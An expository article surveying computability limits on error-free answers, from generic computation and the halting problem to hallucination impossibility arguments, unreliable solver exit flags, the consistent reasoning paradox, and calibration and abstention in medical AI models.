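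If the program never rejects all of these numbers, they stay out of A for good. The program then either accepts one of them, so it does not compute a subset of A, or fails to answer on one. If it rejects them all, Jockusch and Schupp put them into A and start again with a higher limit. If this happens infinitely often, the program rejects at least half of the group's members up to each of infinitely many limits, so the set it accepts can't have density 1. Either way, A ends up with all but finitely many members of every group, so it has density 1.

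### What a small share of abstentions buys

Astor and colleagues show that this impossibility disappears if the program may answer on slightly fewer inputs. For every generic program, there is an announcing one that loses only a small share of the inputs, and that share can be any amount above zero, such as one in a million. Their proof uses a theorem of Downey, Jockusch and Schupp that every computably enumerable set has a computable subset of almost the same density. The inputs that the generic program answers form such a set, so the new program can answer on the computable subset and abstain everywhere else.

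For the set A, a simple version of the method works. The program divides the numbers into blocks, each running from one power of 2 to the next. To answer for n, it lists members of A until 99.9% of the block containing n has appeared. It answers "yes" if n is among them and abstains otherwise. Because A has density 1, all but finitely many blocks reach 99.9%, and the program can abstain on the early blocks. In the long run it abstains on at most 0.2% of inputs. Lowering that rate to zero would require a larger and larger share of each successive block, and the program could then run forever, because no program can compute how quickly the gaps in A thin out.

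Some problems that have a coarse solution but no generic one also allow this, but others, such as the set S, do not. Always answering "no" is right about S on almost every input. But a program that is never wrong about S can answer "yes" only for members of S, which are rare, and "no" only finitely many times, so it must leave almost every input unanswered.

### Deciding whether almost all programs halt

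The halting problem is easy for almost all programs on one standard model of a computer, as Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) show in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. Their model is a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The machine is always in one of n states. For every state and symbol, the program specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and the next state, which may be "halt". There are (4(n+1))^(2n) such programs, or 20,736 with two states. The head starts at the left end of the tape. If it moves off that end, the computation breaks down, and Hamkins and Miasnikov count this as not halting.

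Their method runs a program for at most n steps. If the program halts or its head falls off the tape before any state repeats, the method gives the answer. Otherwise, the method abstains. As n grows, the share of programs on which it abstains goes to zero.

This works because, in a randomly chosen program, the instructions for a state the machine has not yet visited are equally likely to move the head left or right. The head therefore moves like a random walk until a state repeats. Half of all programs fall off the tape at the first step. Among programs with many states, about 62.5% have fallen off after three steps and 69% after five. George Pólya proved that a random walk of this kind eventually falls off with probability 1, and a machine with enough states rarely repeats one before that happens. By a rough calculation, however, the method settles 99% of programs only when they have tens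 of millions of states.

The result depends on the head falling off the end of the tape in nearly all of these programs before they do anything interesting. The argument fails if the tape extends in both directions, because there is no end to fall off. For Turing machines of any type, Hamkins and Miasnikov could show only that about 13.5% of programs are easy to decide, because they contain no instruction that leads to "halt". Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen still described the two-way case as open in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (2015).

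Bienvenu and colleagues also studied languages that do not waste programs in this way. They call a language optimal if the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. A language in which an ever smaller share of programs did anything useful would not qualify, because the useful programs would have to be longer. In an optimal language, every algorithm for deciding whether programs halt gives a wrong answer or none on a share of programs that stays above some positive level, which depends on the algorithm, as the programs get longer. This rules out even a dense solution, and letting the algorithm toss coins does not help.

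The proof counts the bits needed to describe H, the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knows H can run all these programs in parallel until H of them have halted, and then knows that the rest never will. Describing H therefore takes n bits, give or take a constant. Suppose an algorithm failed on only 2^(n−d) of the programs. Counting its "yes" answers would give H to within roughly that number, and a correction of about n − d bits would make the count exact. Apart from the few bits needed to specify d and the algorithm, this description of H would be about d bits too short. So d can't grow without limit as n grows, and the share of failures, roughly 2^(−d), can't go to zero.

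### What a set of density zero can contain

Density counts all inputs equally, but people use some inputs much more often than others. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that if every text counts as a C++ program, almost every program has a syntax error and does nothing. Everything of interest about C++ then happens on a set of density 0. Most strings of letters are likewise gibberish, so a program could handle almost all of them correctly and still fail on every question a person would type.

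Jockusch and Schupp show that one can hide any problem in this way. Take a set of numbers that no program can decide, and write each number n as a string of n zeros. The new problem is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones represents a member of the set. A program that answers "no" to any string containing a 1, and never answers on the rest, is generic. Of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 digits, it leaves only 21 unanswered, but those 21 include every case of the original problem up to that length. If each hard question instead has so many equivalent encodings that it takes up a fixed share of the inputs, no generic solution exists. The density of failures therefore depends on how the inputs are encoded as well as on the problem.

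In the 1970s, Albert Meyer asked what fraction of logical sentences a program could classify. According to Astor and colleagues, he wrote that the hope for automatic theorem proving was to decide a reasonable fraction of the "interesting" sentences, then dropped the word "interesting" so that he could state his question precisely.

Sometimes the hard cases don't come up in practice. The simplex algorithm, a method for planning problems such as allocating resources, takes exponentially long on specially constructed examples, but Jockusch and Schupp note that it runs hundreds of times a day and is always fast. Nobody could have learned this from density alone, because the inputs that people will ever submit to a program form a finite set, and every finite set has density 0.

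### Does diagonalisation make language models' errors inevitable?

The proof about H and D uses diagonalisation, a method that rules out every item on a list by constructing something that disagrees with each one. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) apply this method to language models. They treat a model as a program that returns an output for every input, and count any difference from the target function as a hallucination.

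List the models h0, h1, h2 and so on, including every stage of their training, and list the inputs s0, s1, s2 and so on. For each input, choose a target value that differs from the outputs of all models up to that point in the list. In this invented example, the target is one more than the largest of those outputs:

| | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| h1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| h2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
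| Target | 5 | 2 | 8 |

Model h0 is wrong everywhere, h1 is wrong from s1 onwards, and h2 from s2 onwards. Every model on the list is wrong on all but finitely many inputs, whatever its size, design or training data. If a program can generate the list, the target is computable too.

The mathematics is correct, but the target is a function that nobody wants, built only to differ from the models' outputs. The theorem shows that no model can learn every computable function. It leaves open whether a model can learn the ones people care about, such as the right diagnosis for each scan. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further and concludes from a similar argument that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That is true for the constructed target, but the argument doesn't establish an error rate for any ordinary task.

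Xu and colleagues also point out that a model that has to answer quickly can't list all strings of n letters made from a and b, because there are 2^n of them, which is over a billion for n = 30. They add that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the target from elsewhere, such as a database.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that a model will be wrong on infinitely many inputs and ask how likely those errors are. Suppose users send input s0 half of the time, s1 a quarter of the time, s2 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every input from s20 onwards is wrong on infinitely many inputs, with density 1, but users meet an error less than once in a million uses. Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any target and any distribution of inputs, a suitable training method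 can make the probability of an error as small as desired, given enough correct examples from the same distribution.

The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorises its examples and returns a blank for everything else. Its examples must include nearly all the inputs up to the length that users commonly send. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion possible inputs of ten characters. Suzuki and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about language, no method does much better in the worst case. Their theorem is therefore no reason to expect few errors from real models, and it does not cover distribution shift. It does refute the claim that diagonalisation explains the errors people encounter. Suzuki and colleagues trace those errors to the data or the algorithm, while Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*,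 blame training and tests that reward guessing. The memorising program's errors are blanks, so a user would notice them, though Suzuki and colleagues do not emphasise this.

### Does abstention escape the argument?

A model that never answers is never wrong. Xu and colleagues reply that a useful model must eventually answer some question outside its training data, and that one can then choose a target for which that answer is wrong. This is true, but the target again depends on the model. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) considers a hypothetical request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate, and defines a refusal as a failure to complete the task. A refusal may well be a failure, but it isn't silent, because the user can see that the model did not answer.

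*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) gives a better account of what a program gives up by abstaining. Take a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. It proves some statements, refutes others, and leaves the rest undecided. Suppose a program always stops, answers "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and may abstain on the rest. The statements it answers "yes" to would form a computable set that contains everything provable and nothing refutable. Logicians proved long ago that no such set exists. Any program that always stops must therefore answer wrongly or abstain on some statements that the theory settles.

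A program that searches through all possible proofs finds the answer for every provable or refutable statement but runs forever on the others. This is the same gap as the one between generic and announcing programs, and the result of Astor and colleagues applies here too. For any margin above zero, some announcing program is never wrong and answers a share of statements within that margin of the proof search's share. The obstacle doesn't arise in some parts of mathematics, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can decide every statement. Imamura notes, however, that this doesn't guarantee that a deployed language model will answer correctly.

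## Can an algorithm tell that its own answer is wrong?

A program can read a whole number or a line of text in full, but not a number such as √2, which has infinitely many digits. Even 1/3 has no exact form in the binary notation that computers use. Programs that solve optimisation problems or reconstruct images therefore work with approximate inputs, and a tiny uncertainty in the input sometimes causes a large uncertainty in the answer. For some of these problems, no program can always find a good answer or always determine whether an answer is good.

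### A solution that jumps

Mathematicians study such inputs with a model in which the program may request any number of digits but never has all of them. It names a whole number k, receives a value within 2^(−k) of the true input, and can then ask again with a larger k. It has to work whichever of the permitted approximations it receives. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The extended Smale's 9th problem*, use this model to study several standard optimisation problems. (The title refers to a list of problems for the 21st century by the mathematician Stephen Smale.)

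One of their examples is a linear program, a problem of finding the lowest cost under linear conditions:

minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − d)x₂ = 1, with x₁ and x₂ both non-negative.

The allowed points form a line segment. The objective function equals 1 at the corner (1, 0) and 1/(1 − d) at the corner (0, 1/(1 − d)).

- If d is slightly above zero, the second corner costs more than 1, so the solution is (1, 0).
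- If d is slightly below zero, the second corner costs less than 1, so the solution is close to (0, 1).
- If d is exactly zero, every point on the segment costs 1, so all of them are solutions.

As d changes sign, the solution jumps from one corner to the other, a distance of about 1.4.

Suppose a program always stops with an answer, whether d is positive, negative or zero. If d = 0 and every approximation the program receives is 0, it stops after finitely many requests, the most accurate of which had, say, k = 50. If d had been 2^(−51) or −2^(−51), the program could have received the same zeros and returned the same answer. The solutions for those two values are 1.4 apart, so the answer is off by at least about 0.7 for one of them, however fast the computer is.

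If d is never zero, a program can request digits until it can determine the sign of d, then return the right corner. But d may be arbitrarily close to zero, so no time limit is long enough for every input. If d is known to be at least 0.001 away from zero, a single request with k = 10 is enough.

### Solvers that report success

Bastounis and colleagues gave this linear program to linprog, a solver in the mathematical software MATLAB that offers three algorithms. Along with its answer, linprog returns an exit flag meant to show whether it succeeded.

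| d | Error, dual simplex | Error, interior point | Error, older interior point | Exit flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−1) | 0 | 0 | under 0.0001 | Success |
| 2^(−24) | 0 | 0 | under 0.0001 | Success |
| 2^(−26) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.12 | Success |
| 2^(−28) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.46 | Success |
| 2^(−30) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.71 | Success |

At d = 2^(−26), which is about 0.000000015, two of the algorithms return the wrong corner. The third drifts away from the right corner, and by d = 2^(−30) its error equals the distance to the middle of the segment. The exit flag indicates success in every case.

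These failures were avoidable. MATLAB's standard number format stores 1 − 2^(−26) exactly, and a program that compared the objective values at the two corners would get every row right. The impossibility argument rules out a program that is right for every d, but these solvers fail on values of d well within the range a program could handle.

The second test used MATLAB's lasso command. Lasso is a statistical method that explains data with as few variables as possible by penalizing the total size of their coefficients. Two variables became nearly identical as d shrank. The command has no exit flag but can issue a warning. With default settings, it gave wrong coefficients for seven of the eight values of d, with no warnings. With the strictest tolerance, it gave six wrong answers, four of them with a warning. Bastounis and colleagues then also allowed a practically unlimited number of steps.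 One correct answer took 23 minutes, and three runs had produced nothing after 12 hours. For the two smallest values of d, the command returned a wrong answer within a hundredth of a second, without a warning. Altogether, 11 of the 15 wrong answers came without a warning.

### A nearly optimal cost does not mean a nearby solution

Optimisation software commonly stops when the cost is within some tolerance of the minimum, and this may explain the exit flags. For d = 2^(−26), the wrong corner costs 1.000000015 and the right one costs 1. It is also easy to prove that no allowed point costs less than 1. Since d is positive,

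x₁ + x₂ ≥ x₁ + (1 − d)x₂ = 1.

This is a valid certificate that the wrong corner's cost is within 0.000000015 of the minimum, but it doesn't bound the corner's distance from the solution, which is 1.4.

Someone who wants the cheapest plan loses almost nothing by using the wrong corner. But in statistics and imaging, people want the solution itself, because its entries are the coefficients of a study or the pixels of an image. A solution is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the right corner only if its objective value is within about 0.07d of the minimum. If d can be arbitrarily small, no fixed tolerance on the objective value guarantees that accuracy.

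### How many digits a program can guarantee

An answer has K correct digits if it is within 10^(−K) of a solution. Bastounis and colleagues proved a theorem about linear programming, lasso and basis pursuit, a related method that looks for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. For every K above 2, there is a set of inputs on which all of the following hold:

- No program produces K correct digits on every input.
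- Some program produces K − 1 correct digits on every input, but no time limit is long enough for all of them.
- Some program produces K − 2 correct digits on every input, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

An invented example with K = 3 shows how each extra digit can be much harder to get. Suppose the answer is the sum of two terms. The first is 0 or 0.005, depending on the sign of a number that may be zero. If that number is zero, either value is right. The second term is 0 or 0.05, depending on the sign of a number that is never zero. Returning 0.0275, the middle of the range, requires no computation and gives one correct digit. Finding the second sign reduces the error to 0.0025, which gives two correct digits, but there is no limit on how long this can take. A third digit requires the first sign, which no program can always find.

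Randomness helps only a little. In the linear program, picking a corner at random is right with probability at least 1/2, and the theorem shows that no randomised algorithm that always stops can guarantee more than this on every input in its set. An algorithm that is allowed to run forever can guarantee 2/3, but no more. In the linear program, it could choose with equal probability to return the first corner, return the second corner, or request digits until the sign of d is clear and then return the correct corner. Two of these three choices succeed on any input. If d is not zero, they are the search and one of the corners. If d is zero, the search never ends, but both corners are right.

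The theorem is consistent with Leonid Khachiyan's result that an algorithm can solve linear programs in polynomial time. His result applies to inputs that are fractions, and the time depends on how many digits it takes to write them down. It doesn't cover irrational inputs, which would take infinitely many digits.

Condition numbers, which numerical analysts use to find problems that are sensitive to small changes, would not identify these inputs. The theorem holds even for inputs whose three standard condition numbers are modest, at most 3.2, 4 and 179. Conversely, Bastounis and colleagues found problems with an infinite condition number that a program can solve quickly.

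### Why checking can be harder than solving

Bastounis and colleagues proved that even a separate program sometimes cannot compute a reliable exit flag. For each of these optimisation problems, there is a set of inputs on which no program can always decide whether a given solver's answer has K correct digits, and no randomised program can do so with probability above 1/2 on every input. The theorem is limited to solvers whose outputs always lie close to the solution of some problem in the set, because a solver that returned an obviously impossible value whenever it failed would be easy to check.

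For some inputs, deciding whether an answer is right is strictly harder than finding a right answer. Suppose a solver returns (1, 0) for every d in the linear program.

1. A reliable exit flag would be enough to solve the problem. If the flag reports success, return (1, 0). If it reports failure, d must be negative, so return the other corner.
2. A right answer is not enough to compute the flag. Suppose somebody supplies the second corner and guarantees that it is a solution. Then d is either negative, which makes (1, 0) wrong, or zero, which makes (1, 0) right as well. No finite number of digits can distinguish zero from every negative number.

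The second step depends on the problem having more than one right answer. Bastounis and colleagues also describe inputs for which an algorithm cannot compute the flag from the input alone but can with access to a true solution. So the theorem does not show that answer keys are useless for checking in general.

It also allows a flag with a third value, "undecided". In the linear program, a checker could request 100 binary digits of d and report "undecided" if it still could not determine the sign. The checker would never be wrong, and it would give a definite result unless d was extraordinarily close to zero.

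### Are the difficult inputs contrived?

Bastounis and colleagues used random problems to address the objection that these inputs would not arise in practice. In 1,200 trials, they gave lasso and another established program, spgl1, a single equation with N unknowns and random coefficients, and counted an answer as a success if it had two correct digits. The right answer uses only the unknown with the largest coefficient. When coefficients are spread evenly over a range, the largest two get closer together as N grows, and the success rate of spgl1 fell accordingly. Bastounis and colleagues say that it tends to zero, but leave the proof to later work. With bell-curve or exponential coefficients, the success rate fell at first but should eventually rise again, because the right answer shrinks towards zero.

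The experiment shows that near-ties can arise without anyone constructing them. But a few lines of code would solve these problems by picking the largest coefficient, so the errors again come from the solvers. A single equation is also far simpler than most real applications.

Their positive theorem is more relevant to practice. In imaging, basis pursuit allows only images whose predicted measurements are within a noise level η of the real ones. Suppose the scanner meets a standard condition, the robust nullspace property, which roughly means that any change that barely alters the measurements must be spread over many pixels. Then the smallest error a program can guarantee lies between η/2 and a constant times η, and a program can achieve the upper bound in polynomial time. Noise of size η limits the accuracy of the image to about that level anyway, so the digits that no program can compute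 would mean little. If η is zero, a program can compute any number of digits.

However, the constant is more than 240 under the theorem's assumptions. With η = 0.001, no program can guarantee an accuracy better than 0.0005, but the proven guarantee covers only accuracies of about 0.24 or worse. The best accuracy a program can guarantee could be anywhere in between.

The proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, also required solving cases of a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. Thomas Hales and his collaborators had to determine, for more than 50,000 linear programs with inexact inputs, whether the cost could stay within a given limit. In each case, some allowed point had a cost strictly below the limit, so finitely many digits were enough to confirm it.

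### Networks that exist but that nobody can compute

The same difficulty can affect network training. For a fixed d in the linear program, one network could always return (1, 0) and another (0, 1/(1 − d)). At least one of them is exactly right, so a perfect network exists. But no training procedure that receives d only approximately can always select a correct network, because running the selected network would then solve the linear program.

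Colbrook, Antun and Hansen studied the gap between the existence of a good network and the ability to compute it in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022). Their preprint, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, describes well-conditioned problems for which good networks provably exist but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can train them. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) reports that the same researchers also proved that an algorithm can compute an accurate, stable network under certain conditions, for instance for MRI-like measurements of images with few significant components.

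Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, showed that the barrier remains even if every input is a number that some program can compute to any accuracy, and even under the weakest common definition of a computable function. They also cite work showing that the barrier disappears for an imaginary machine that stores real numbers exactly, so it arises from solving these problems on digital computers. Their proof covers reconstruction by basis pursuit and lasso. They consider it highly unlikely, but not impossible, that a completely different approach would avoid the barrier.

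A second kind of result concerns networks that exist but ordinary training does not find. In classification, a network is unstable if a tiny change to the input changes the label it assigns. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, proved that for many simple classification tasks, a network of fixed size can label all the training and test examples correctly and still be unstable. A single tiny change to at most two of the input numbers makes it wrong on several examples. Another network is correct on all the examples and stable around them, but its size has to depend on the data. According to the paper, the unstable network relies on a feature that matches the labels well but is easily disturbed.

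The theorem requires many examples relative to the size of the network. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the number is about a billion times an unspecified constant, and for ten such layers it is about 10^45 times that constant. Unless the constant is tiny, the theorem doesn't apply to large networks trained on realistic amounts of data. The size of the changes that the better network can tolerate also shrinks quickly as the amount of data grows.

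An algorithm that cannot find the best weights may still find a good network. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always find the loss-minimising weights of a certain shallow network, but notes that this result concerns the weights and not the function the network computes. Very different weights can give nearly the same outputs, just as distant points in the linear program can have nearly the same objective value.

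In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) found similar limits for classifiers. For example, no program can always decide from finitely many digits whether a number is at least zero. They also proved that no algorithm can predict in general when a program that approximates such a classifier will fail. These problems disappear if the inputs are rounded to a fixed grid, because a program can read a rounded number exactly. But no program can always determine which grid value faithfully represents the original number, so the difficulty moves to the rounding step. Boche and colleagues also showed that learning becomes possible in some cases if the trained network only has to be approximately right.

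### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to AI systems that answer questions in words. Its main example is the earlier linear program in medical terms. A patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, each delivering a given dose per second, and the question is how to minimise the total time. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment alone, while with equal rates any division of the time is right.

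The argument has several steps:

1. Many sentences can describe the same number. A question can state a rate as "1 divided by 2", or give a computer program that prints closer and closer approximations to it.
2. If each problem comes with only one description, some AI answers every question correctly. It can store the one sentence that describes equal rates. For every other sentence, it calculates digits of both rates until they differ.
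3. Consistent reasoning means giving a correct answer to every description of the same problem. Infinitely many sentences describe equal rates, and no program can recognise them all.
4. An AI that accepts every description and always answers is therefore wrong on infinitely many sentences, however much time and memory it has.
5. No checker can detect all of these errors, even with access to correct solutions, for the same reason that the exit flag can be impossible to compute.
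6. An AI that reasons consistently and is never wrong must therefore sometimes reply "I don't know".

One can build a sentence on which a particular AI fails by setting the first rate to 1 and describing the second with a program that contains the AI's code. In outline, this program keeps printing 1 while it runs the AI on the same question. When the AI answers, the program shifts the rate up or down, by less than the error margin of the values already printed, in whichever direction makes the answer wrong. In MATLAB, such a sentence is at most 3,300 characters longer than the AI's code.

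The paper also proves that an AI may have a right answer that no AI can prove correct. A system with a time limit can still be trustworthy. It calculates digits of both rates for M minutes. If the digits show that the rates differ, it names the faster treatment and gives the digits as proof. Otherwise it replies "I don't know". It can answer for any two different rates if M is large enough, but it always replies "I don't know" when the rates are equal, although any answer would have been right.

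The "I don't know" function of such a system is 1 for the sentences it can eventually answer and 0 for the others. No program can compute this function, because it could then decide whether two rates are equal. A program can only start at 0 and switch permanently to 1 once it finds a difference. Problems of this type form a class called Σ₁. As with the generic programs of the previous section, a user who is still waiting can't tell whether an answer will come. The time limit M makes the system abstain instead of running indefinitely, but it also makes the system abstain on some questions that a longer run would have answered.

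Σ₁ is a class in the Solvability Complexity Index, which sorts problems by how many successive limits a program needs to reach the answer. *Foundational Analysis Of The Solvability Complexity Index* (2026) points out that the index's basic definitions deliberately leave open what kind of machine does the computing. This makes impossibility results very broad, but a claim that a solution exists still has to specify the machine.

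### What the paradox implies for AI systems

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level intelligence, would be fallible in this way. They argue that an AGI must be able to pass for a person in conversation, and must therefore reason consistently about arithmetic, as people do. They also argue that an AGI can't limit the length of its inputs, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of 00…01 however long the string was.

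The paper's argument is weakest in how it defines consistent reasoning. People give the same answer to "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?", the paper's opening example, but they do not correctly answer every question whose numbers come from arbitrary computer programs, and the theorem needs questions of that kind. A system could match people on ordinary paraphrases without being consistent in the theorem's sense. The result also applies only to systems that never decline to answer, and people sometimes do.

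The paper's claim that an AGI "cannot be 'almost sure'" needs a similar qualification. The probability in the theorem is over the checker's own coin tosses on a fixed input. If a randomised checker is right with probability above 1/2 on every input in a set, one can build a checker that tosses no coins and is always right on that set. The theorem does not rule out a checker that is right on 95% of the questions people ask. The paper's chatbot examples, in which systems solved one dosage problem and failed another, come from 2024 models and are weak evidence about current ones.

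*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) draws on the theorem to propose that benchmarks should reward systems for approximating an "I don't know" function. It does not apply the theorem directly to language models, because it does not claim that they reason consistently in the sense the theorem requires.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that a system that is both accurate and trusted fails on some tasks that a person can easily and provably solve. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. In one example, similar to Turing's argument, a program queries the system about whether the program itself will run forever, and stops only if the answer is "yes". Either definite answer would be false, so an accurate system must abstain, which leaves the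 question unanswered, and the program runs forever. A person who trusts the system can work this out, but the system can't output "yes" without making the program stop. The task is built around the system that fails it, like the targets built to defeat a particular language model.

### A valid certificate for a different argument

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine a case in which the check succeeds but may not apply to the text people read. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. It also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the Lean version states the theorem correctly and passes the check, the theorem is true, but the written proof may still be wrong because the two may contain different arguments.

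In a small experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean check passed even though the original argument was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes material. One written lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in the Lean version than in the written one. They claim only that the Lean check does not establish that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. They also argue that no algorithm can faithfully resolve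 the ambiguities in every mathematical text, and that doing so is harder than the halting problem. This is a worst-case claim about all possible texts, and people can still find and correct mismatches like these by comparing the two versions line by line.

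## How well do confidence scores and abstention catch wrong outputs?

An alarm that catches most errors would be useful, even though no algorithm can always tell whether its own answer is wrong. Most alarms for learned models start from a confidence score, a number meant to be high when the output is right and low when it is wrong. The system answers if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator, and otherwise abstains or passes the input to a person.

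### Calibration, answer rate and the error rate among answers

Write c(x) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that a system attaches to its output for input x. The system is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(output is right | c(x) = p) = p.

The statistician Philip Dawid described calibration using weather forecasts. It should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Testers usually sort outputs into bins of similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated system.

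Two other quantities describe a system that abstains below a threshold τ:

- answer rate = P(c(x) ≥ τ)
- error rate among answers = P(output is wrong and c(x) ≥ τ) / P(c(x) ≥ τ)

A perfectly calibrated classifier can still produce many silent failures, as Bungert and colleagues point out. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs. It has 95% confidence in 600 of them, of which 30 are wrong, and 60% confidence in the other 400, of which 160 are wrong. This model is calibrated. With a confidence threshold of 90%, its answer rate is 60%, its error rate among answers is 5%, and it produces 30 silent wrong outputs. A second calibrated model makes the same 190 mistakes but has 81% confidence in every output. No threshold separates its right outputs from its wrong ones, so it either answers everything, with 190 silent errors, or answers nothing.

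Improving calibration may not improve error detection. Deep classifiers are often overconfident, and *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that temperature scaling reliably reduces this problem. The method divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. In a two-class model, scores 4 apart give a top probability of 98%, and dividing them by 2 lowers it to 88%. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that this doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence. That is strictly true for two classes, but with more, some inputs can change places. If the ranking stays the same, a system that answers the same share of inputs makes the same errors as before.

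### When answering beats abstaining

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average under the 3-point penalty and −1 point under the 9-point penalty.

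*Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces this idea to the reject option of C. K. Chow, who formalised the trade-off between errors and abstentions decades ago. The rule also works for problems where no program can compute an exact "I don't know" function, because it only needs probabilities. But it needs the true probability p, and the system has only its confidence score c(x). If the system reports 95% confidence when the true chance of being correct is 80%, it answers at t = 0.9 and loses a point per answer on average.

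### Calibrated on average, overconfident on a group

Calibration measures average accuracy over all outputs with the same confidence. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in its diagnosis of each of 1,000 scans. It is right on 855 of 900 scans of a common condition (95%) and on 45 of 100 scans of a rare one (45%). It is therefore right on 900 of the 1,000 scans, so its 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who knows that a patient belongs to the second group should not trust it.

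*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays on 864 cases, half of which showed pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). In an extreme case, a model called MedGemma had an average confidence of 99.2% but was right only 66.3% of the time, and it detected just 38% of the pneumothoraces. That average means at most about 16% of its outputs had a confidence below 95%, so a 95% threshold would have let through at least about half of its errors. The failing models rejected pneumothorax more firmly than any other finding. Another model, Lingshu, was less overconfident, with 84.1% confidence and 76.7% accuracy.

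Developers can calibrate separately for each hospital, scanner or age group if they have enough labelled cases from each. They can't do this for patients with pneumothorax, because choosing the right correction would require already knowing who has the condition.

### What the main detectors cannot see

The simplest confidence score is the highest of the probabilities a classifier assigns to its labels. It needs no extra computation and is hard to outperform. But it measures how far one label is ahead of the others, so it can be high even when none of them fits. In a piecewise-linear network, the gap between two labels' raw scores can keep growing as an input moves further outside the training range. With only two labels, a gap of 4 gives a top probability of 98% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, so an input far outside that range can get a higher confidence than any familiar one.

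The score also discards information. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) examines an image classifier that describes each image by 768 numbers before choosing a label. For any given image, small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions have practically no effect on the top probability.

A high confidence score may not depend much on the input. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) covered up the relevant part of each X-ray and checked whether the model's answer changed. For a version of MedGemma, average confidence was 95.0% in right answers that depended on the covered part and 99.7% in right answers that didn't. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 82.3% and 93.5%. The comparison did not include a statistical test. Average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 80.7% to 98.0% across the systems. Asking a model to state its confidence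 in words doesn't solve this. *Answer or Defer?* cites audits on brain MRI in which the average stated confidence in wrong answers was between 82% and 97%.

**Disagreement within an ensemble.** An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task with different random starting points or different parts of the data. Their outputs should agree when the data determine the answer, and may differ otherwise. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by running one network several times, with random units switched off each time.

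An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. Members trained on the same data have the same gaps, which is why FourCastNet, when trained without strong storms, underestimated Hurricane Lee's strength in all 255 forecasts. Making networks agree can remove the warning that disagreement provides without correcting the errors. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) describes a similar check that uses one network. The check alters the appearance of a brain scan, as a different scanner might, and measures how much the tumour outline moves. Training the network to ignore such alterations made the check worse at finding failures and did not make the outlines more accurate.

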